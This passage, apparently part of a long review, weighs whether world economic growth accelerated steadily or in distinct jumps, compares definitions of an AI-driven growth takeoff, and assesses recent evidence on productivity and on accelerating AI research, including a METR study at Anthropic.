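The AI researcher Paul Christiano (not the Christiano who studied breaks in American output) challenged the phase transition explanation in the comments below the post. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and finance. Paul Christiano pointed out that if many separate things drive growth, growth should rise gradually unless they have some reason to change together. Growth had also sped up between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much.

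Garfinkel answered that the changes seem to have come within a few centuries of each other, and that some probably caused others. In Robert Allen's account, for example, trade raised English wages, which made it worthwhile to replace workers with machines that burned cheap coal. Garfinkel attributes much of the earlier growth to trade and to American crops such as potatoes and maize. This history is plausible, but in world data a three-century transition would be hard to distinguish from steady acceleration.

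### Comparing the fits

Hanson's sum of four modes misses the historical figures by 1.8 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best simple hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable constants, a level and a growth rate for each mode, while a simple hyperbola has two. Adding constants nearly always improves a fit, so a fair comparison has to penalise the extra ones.

One common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes a model by ln(n) points for each constant, where n is the number of observations. With Hanson's 54 observations, the penalty for six more constants is 6 × ln 54, or about 24 points. If we treat the average errors as typical ones, the growth modes' better fit improves their score by 2 × 54 × ln(10 / 1.8), or about 185 points, so the criterion would strongly favor them.

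This calculation assumes that the 54 errors are independent, but Hanson notes fluctuations around the fitted curve that last 500 to 1,500 years. Neighbouring errors therefore tend to have the same sign, so the real advantage of the growth modes is smaller than calculated. The simple hyperbola is also a weak alternative to test them against because it does not allow for lasting shocks. In Roodman's four-constant model, a series of negative shocks can keep output far below the smooth curve for centuries without any change in the underlying process.

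Hanson also refitted the models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four modes predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The flexible version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold increase. The first result is impressive, but Hanson chose the form of the model and the number of modes after seeing the twentieth century.

Roodman's formal test was against constant growth, which clearly does not fit the data. But hardly anyone believes that growth has been constant since 10,000 BC, and the test did not include a model with one or more jumps. Roodman also checked whether the accelerating model's errors looked random. For each date, the model gives a range of likely outputs based on the previous observation. If the model is right, the actual figures should fall at random points within these ranges.

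The world output figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher within the ranges Roodman's model predicts, and those from 1960 onwards are progressively lower. When Roodman used only earlier data to predict each figure, output was again unexpectedly high in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and unexpectedly low after 1960.

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman gave more detail on one of these results. When the model was fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 1700, output as high as that of 1820 had a p-value of about 0.1. Roodman concluded that the model could not explain the uneven pace of history as noise, and that "growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic". But Roodman knew of no simple theory that would produce such episodes, and did not think they ruled out further acceleration.

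A p-value of 0.1 is not normally low enough to reject a model. Roodman's error range for population in 1700 is 25 per cent either way, so the starting point is also uncertain. The long runs of high and low errors are stronger evidence against the model, because independent shocks would rarely produce them.

### What early population figures can show

Early estimates of world output mostly follow population, so whether the economy appears to have accelerated steadily or in separate jumps depends heavily on the population figures. The growth rates below come from Kremer's population series, as summarised by Equitable Growth.

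| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.74% |

Growth rose in every period after AD 1000, but it was faster in the last millennium BC than in the fifteen centuries that followed. Averaging over longer periods hides this slowdown. Growth averaged 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.06 per cent from then until 1500. That small acceleration depends on a single estimate, Kremer's figure for the population in AD 1. If the population was 50 per cent larger than he assumed, growth fell from 0.04 to 0.03 per cent instead.

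An error of that size is quite possible. Roodman took error ranges of 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC from a database built for climate research. Published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this is mainly because demographers have copied and adjusted each other's figures. Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

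Before 10,000 BC, the figures are even weaker. Kremer used three estimates that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with newer estimates of 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. Together with about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, these imply that the population doubled roughly every 220,000 to 250,000 years, which is the growth rate of Hanson's hunting mode.

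Roodman found problems with both replacements. The first is based on genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, so it may leave out most of the humans living at the time. The second appears to contain an arithmetic error, because the density and land area in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million. If the figure were 9.65 million, population would have fallen by more than half before farming began, and the hunting mode would disappear.

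Very slow growth before farming fits both steady acceleration and separate jumps. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes very limited technological progress over tens of thousands of years. Paul Christiano accepts that zero growth in that time would be hard to reconcile with continuous acceleration. But Deevey's estimates imply growth of 0.0004 per cent a year between 300,000 and 25,000 BC, and no available evidence could distinguish that from zero.

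#### Radiocarbon dates and smoothed data

Archaeologists can roughly estimate a region's population in each period from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel reviewed several studies that used this method. They often show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, at different times in different regions. The researchers usually link the burst to the start of intensive farming. Roodman thought this evidence was the best part of the review because it suggests that the agricultural revolution consisted of several regional accelerations.

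Paul Christiano doubted that the method could detect a change in growth while people were changing how they lived and what they made. Farmers may leave more remains than foragers even if their population is no larger. Christiano had also seen similar bursts in simulations where the underlying process never changed. Garfinkel was not sure when intensive farming began in each region, and thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the studies were nearly useless for choosing between the accounts. Garfinkel had also tried estimating population from genetic data, but largely gave up on those estimates after a commenter explained that they measure something else. For instance, when one tribe replaces another, genetic diversity can collapse while the total population grows.

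Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues report that periods of constant and accelerating population growth alternated. Growth accelerated until 5500 BC and again from 1500 to 700 BC. It was constant between AD 1100 and 1680, then accelerated until 1966. They obtained their 206 population values by discarding outliers from other scholars' estimates and repeatedly smoothing the rest, so the values are weaker evidence than 206 separate estimates would be. Smoothing can also blur real jumps and create false trends, so the exact dates are not very reliable.

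#### What to believe without good data

Paul Christiano agrees with Garfinkel that the data cannot show whether growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. Both therefore rely on which account seemed more plausible before looking at the data, but they disagree about which one that is. Christiano considers a gradual, irregular rise simpler than two jumps, because a model with jumps has to specify their dates and sizes. Garfinkel gives at least as much weight to the views of economic historians, most of whom describe a distinct change.

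They also disagree about how much the early period matters. In Roodman's figures, world output doubled about seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019. If the chance of an acceleration depends on how often output doubles, as Christiano thinks, the last five centuries are as informative as the previous 11,500 years, and growth sped up during them. But Garfinkel's phase transition took place in the same five centuries, so counting doublings does little to show which account is right.

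### How regional jumps can form a smooth curve

A smooth world curve would not settle the question even if the data were perfect. Suppose the world has ten regions of equal size in 1800. Each grows by 0.1 per cent a year until it industrialises and by 2 per cent a year afterwards, and one region makes this switch every twenty years, starting in 1800. World growth is then:

| Year | 1790 | 1810 | 1830 | 1850 | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 |
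|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 0.10% | 0.33% | 0.62% | 0.94% | 1.26% | 1.52% | 1.72% |

Every region takes off suddenly, yet world growth never jumps by more than 0.2 percentage points. World growth also keeps rising between the switches, because the fast regions produce a growing share of world output. Paul Christiano suspects that apparent breaks in world growth often come from a small group that outgrows everyone else. With the same two growth rates, a group that produces 1 per cent of world output would need about 240 years to produce half of it.

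Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the exchange, argues that each new technology gives a large boost at first and then less and less as it spreads. Many such boosts in quick succession across industries can also look like steady growth.

The European income series fit the regional explanation, since their clearest accelerations are spread from 1807 to 1874. A convincing test would need similar series for regions that developed separately over much longer periods. Roodman considered this but judged the data too poor. The standard source has only six population estimates for the Americas before 1500. Eurasia dominates the world total throughout, so world totals can hide even very sharp takeoffs and are the wrong place to look for them.

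### The slowdown since the 1960s

Von Foerster's curve puts the world population at about 27 billion in 2020, but the actual population was less than 8 billion. World output has also fallen behind its earlier trend, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls the gap over the past half-century very significant. The simple hyperbola therefore no longer describes growth, though it could still describe earlier centuries.

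Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, suggests how Kremer's theory can explain both thousands of years of acceleration and the slowdown that followed. Acceleration depended on higher output leading to more people, who had more ideas. The demographic transition broke that link, because richer families began to have fewer children. If population stops growing, the formula for productivity growth gives a constant rate instead of a rising one.

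Roodman is less sure that steady growth will last, noting in a post for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. This is a good reason not to assume that the present pace is permanent, but it also makes steady acceleration harder to disprove, because its supporters can call any slowdown temporary.

The slowdown is a problem for Hanson too. An industrial mode that doubles output every 15 years grows at 4.7 per cent a year, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000, a rate of 3.7 per cent. Hanson's preferred version fits worse, because it has growth at about 5.5 per cent in 2020 and still rising. Garfinkel's phase transition fits the slowdown best, but mainly because it does not specify how fast the economy should grow after the change.

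## How would a new takeoff be recognised in current data?

Both Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's accelerating curve allow for growth far above today's rate. Some people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause such growth have defined it numerically, but their definitions describe different events, so an economy could meet one without meeting another.

### Three definitions of very fast growth

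Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would differ from industry about as much as industry differed from farming. In the May 2000 version of the model, each of the last three modes doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. (The growth of animal brains counts as the mode before hunting.) Hanson divided industry's estimated doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios and got a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

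The dates are much less precise. If output has to grow as much under industry as it did under hunting or farming, the switch was due in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. The speed also depends on the model, since the simple sum of modes allows doubling times from 0.05 to 4 years.

Paul Christiano proposed a test in February 2018 for whether AI takes off slowly or fast. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives the wording. A takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same should hold on other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year period in which it doubles, so the test works only if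 the four years end before the one year begins. With Y for world output and s for the start of the first one-year doubling, a takeoff is slow if

Y(t) ≥ 2 × Y(t − 4) for some t no later than s

A four-year doubling takes average growth of 19 per cent a year, so "slow" is a relative term.

Davidson set a simpler threshold in June 2021, under which growth is explosive if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 per cent. This estimate combines a chance of over 30 per cent that capable enough AI arrives in time with a chance of over one third that explosive growth then follows.

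| Forecast | What would count | When | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, June 1998 | World output doubles in one month to four years | Within about 50 years | A change from one constant rate to another |
| Hanson, May 2000 | It doubles in 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century | The same |
| Hanson, June 2008 | It doubles in a week to a month | Overdue, or by about 2075 | The same |
| Christiano, February 2018 | It doubles in four years before it doubles in one | No date | How quickly growth accelerates |
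| Davidson, June 2021 | It grows by more than 30% a year | By 2100 | A rate, reached by continuing acceleration |

The 1998 forecast comes from Hanson's mailing-list post *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and the 2008 forecast from his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. In the article, Hanson expects growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold, which would shorten the 15-year doubling time he gives for the present economy to between three weeks and three months. A doubling time of a week to a month seems to be based instead on a six-year doubling time, which the industrial mode has not yet reached.

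As of December 2026, growth in world output has been far below all of these rates. Christiano's test has no result yet, because neither doubling has happened, and the deadlines of the others are decades away. The dates of 1976 and 1996 had already passed when Hanson published them. Forecasts with shorter deadlines are easier to check. In a discussion at Econlib (2004), the commenter Mark Bahner predicted that world income per head would grow by 3 per cent a year in 2000–10, 5 per cent in 2010–20 and 7 per cent in 2020–30, and promised to admit he was wrong if it did not. Growth in the 2010s was about half the predicted rate at best.

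### Can a takeoff meet one definition and fail another?

Davidson's theory brings back Kremer's feedback, with AI systems in place of extra people, so growth would keep accelerating. But crossing the 30 per cent threshold would not show that growth was still accelerating, because a sudden step to 35 per cent would also count. Davidson's definition, as worded, also sets no minimum duration, so a world economy that lost a quarter of its output and regained it a year later would qualify.

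Christiano's "slow" takeoff could feel very abrupt, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains. Suppose that AI can replace people in any work, that its output triples every year, and that the rest of the economy grows by 2 per cent. If AI starts at about half a per cent of world output, growth in successive years is

2.9, 4.6, 9.5, 22, 52 and 101 per cent

Output more than doubles in the four years before the final year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though growth rises from an ordinary rate to an extreme one in six years.

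Hanson's next mode would probably be fast by the same definition. If it had a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and took over as gradually, in Hanson's formula, as industry did, output would grow by only about 50 to 85 per cent in the four years before the first annual doubling. The figure would depend on how fast the industrial economy was growing by then. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected annual doubling to begin within three years of the first noticeable change, and a millionfold increase within two more.

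AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for takeoffs that were fast in this sense and found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. A similar acceleration probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began. The Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. Both fast takeoffs are weak precedents because the evidence for them depends on the speculative early population figures, which are for dates a thousand years or more apart.

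### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In a paper circulated from 2015 and published in a journal in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for changes that should appear in an economy before growth explodes. He used "singularity" to mean a large break in the growth trend.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, describes a model by Nordhaus in which labour stays constant and capital becomes 10 per cent more effective every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1.25. When it is above 1, capital's share of income rises as capital gets cheaper, and growth accelerates even though the pace of invention stays the same.

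The size of the effect is easy to work out. In this kind of model,

capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity, so the exponent is 0.2. Leave aside any growth in the amount of capital, and suppose that capital begins with a third of all income. Output then grows by a third of 10 per cent, or 3.3 per cent a year. After ten years capital's share is 38 per cent and growth is 3.8 per cent. It takes about 150 years for the share to reach 90 per cent and growth to reach 9 per cent.

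Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them mainly to American data.

| Indicator | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speed up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | It was rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Fall rapidly | It was falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rise | It was slowly falling |
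| Information technology's share of capital | Rise until it dominates | It was rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speed up | It was slowing |

Four of the six predictions failed. Productivity growth, wage growth and capital relative to output were moving the wrong way, and the price of capital goods was not falling fast enough. The other two indicators were moving the right way, but so slowly that a singularity would be very far off. The discussion-forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?* gives Nordhaus's conclusion as "not before 2100".

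These results are good evidence that no gradual explosion of the kind in the model was under way, but weaker evidence against other kinds. For example, wage growth need not speed up if machines can do nearly everything people do. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected wages to fall in that case, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. A sudden switch might also give no warning in data this slow-moving. In Hanson's simulation of the next growth mode from 2000, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value (for example, from 5 to 5.3 per cent). The year before, the effect is less than 0.4 per cent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

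Davidson accepted that the absence of these signs was a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years of 2021, but thought it was weak evidence about later decades. Davidson also suggested that the rapid growth of machine learning might be an early sign.

In a 2026 paper, the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a conclusion close to Nordhaus's by a different route. They argue that "weak links", tasks that are essential to production and that machines are slow to take over, will hold growth back. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and machines take over nine of them at no cost. Output per hour rises tenfold and then stops rising, because the tenth hour remains. Spread over fifty years, that increase would amount to growth of 4.7 per cent a year, more than twice the usual American rate but far below 30 per cent.

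According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti expect output to be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion to be detectable perhaps after 2100. That 4 per cent gain adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, too little for any test to detect in fourteen years of data. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes the same argument but leaves the outcome more open, calling it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, with weak links slowing the process.

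### Why the first figures are hard to read

Statisticians take months to compile figures for world output, and that delay matters a lot if growth is changing every year. In the example where AI output triples, growth of 4.6 per cent would attract little attention, because world output grew faster than that in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. Growth of 9.5 per cent the following year would be unprecedented, but by the time statisticians published that figure, the economy would already be in the next year, when growth is 22 per cent.

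Revisions can erase or create smaller changes. Productivity here means output per hour, and the early estimates of both output and hours rely on incomplete returns. Suppose the first figures show output up by 2.5 per cent and hours up by 1 per cent, so that productivity grows by about 1.5 per cent. If fuller payroll records later show that hours did not rise at all, this small correction raises productivity growth to 2.5 per cent, an acceleration as large as many that economists argue about.

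Business cycles create another kind of false acceleration. Firms often keep more workers than they need in a recession, so output per hour falls, then jumps when those workers become busy again. Heavy layoffs can also raise output per hour for a while. An observer has to follow productivity through much of a cycle before treating a rise as a new trend.

New goods may hide a real acceleration, because official price indexes are slow to reflect improvements in quality. The error in measured growth is roughly the new good's share of spending multiplied by the improvement that statisticians miss each year. If AI services were 1 per cent of spending and improved by 50 per cent a year more than the index recorded, measured growth would be half a percentage point too low. Statisticians also missed some of the improvement in earlier new goods, such as cars and antibiotics, so the error can hide an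 acceleration only if it has grown.

Rules for identifying accelerations add a further delay. An acceleration that began in 2026 could not pass the eight-year filter until the figures for 2033 were published, and the Minneapolis Fed's rule would need another two decades. A contributor to the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines American output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then again in seven. A cautious observer would wait until the end of those seven years to say that a new growth mode might have begun. The contributor argues that the point of no return could have passed by then. This is a reason not to rely on GDP alone for a warning, but it does not make some other series a measure of economic takeoff.

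### How long America took to notice two changes

The United States has had two well-known changes in productivity growth since the Second World War. Output per hour in American business grew by almost 3 per cent a year until 1973, by about 1.5 per cent until 1995 and by nearly 3 per cent again until about 2005.

The slowdown at first had an obvious temporary explanation, because the price of oil had quadrupled and a deep recession followed. Productivity might have recovered along with the economy, but by the end of the 1970s it had not, and economists were looking for lasting causes. They therefore took about six years to recognise the change, and statistical proof took longer, if it ever came. The break in output was not significant in Lawrence Christiano's corrected test of 1988, and Baek's ordinary estimates of its date still varied by decades.

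The revival after 1995 was just as hard to see at first, and official figures showed little of it for several years. In October 1999 the government began to count software as investment, which raised estimated growth for much of the decade. As late as May 2000, Hanson wrote of a "recent small increase in U.S. growth rates" that some people attributed to a new industrial revolution. In a 2001 paper on structural breaks, Hansen found strong evidence of a break between 1992 and 1996, but only for productivity in durable goods manufacturing.

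A delay of about five years is close to the shortest one could expect. If annual productivity growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rise of 1.5 points takes four years to reach two standard errors, even for someone who knows when it began. The revival lasted only about ten years, and economists had barely agreed that it was real before it ended.

### Has a new productivity revival begun?

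Some economists think America is now in another revival. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, saw a "productivity revival" and a move from experimenting with AI to making real use of it. He had found a small group of "power users" who automate whole chains of tasks and finish in hours what used to take weeks, while many firms still use AI very little. But he cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and that political or monetary shocks could cancel the gains.

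In Brynjolfsson's productivity J-curve, firms that adopt a major technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, and national accounts leave out much of this investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms prepare and too high when the benefits arrive. If this is happening now, part of a sudden rise could be the delayed result of earlier investment, and the underlying acceleration would be more gradual than the figures suggest.

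Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics drew a stronger conclusion from data on the information and communication technology sector. Output there rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and Fortune quotes Brown as saying this implies that AI is "making a large contribution to productivity growth". Brown attributed earlier job cuts to overhiring during the pandemic, but noted that the cuts had continued through a boom. That makes AI a plausible cause, but a few quarters of data from one sector are not enough to separate it from other reasons for cutting staff, and they are weak evidence about productivity elsewhere.

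The long-run view had changed little by August 2026. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that new technologies used across the whole economy have not pushed American growth above its historical average of about 2 per cent a year. A return to the productivity growth of 1995–2005 would be welcome and might count as a growth acceleration under some of the looser rules, but it would fall far short of all the forecasters' definitions.

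### Faster progress in AI and faster growth in output

There is better evidence of an acceleration in AI itself. Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. In a study published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

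Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main series, AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025.

| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
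| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR was less certain than the interval in the first row suggests, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It thought the result with all developers included may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

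In economic historians' terms, this is a change from one positive rate to a higher one, with only a year of data after the break. Two average rates cannot show whether progress will settle at the new pace or keep accelerating. Some readers expect it to keep accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, less than a year away. METR's finding of no clear bottlenecks gives this view some support, but the extrapolation assumes that progress will keep accelerating, which the comparison cannot establish.

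Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. The company can also meet it by expecting such progress before observing it, which no test for an economic takeoff would allow.

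METR's series does not measure output, wages or hours worked. It covers one company's models on well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes it is unclear how far the results apply to more complex work. An index of test scores also has no natural unit, so a faster rise has no fixed value in money. Because GDP weights each product by its price, a doubling of output means twice as much of what people pay for.

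Computers show that a technology can improve much faster than the economy grows. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Computing power therefore grew by more than 40 per cent a year for half a century, well above Davidson's threshold, while American output per head kept growing by about 2 per cent a year. AI could have a larger effect if it replaced people in nearly all work, which Davidson's forecast depends on, but METR did not measure how close AI is to doing so.
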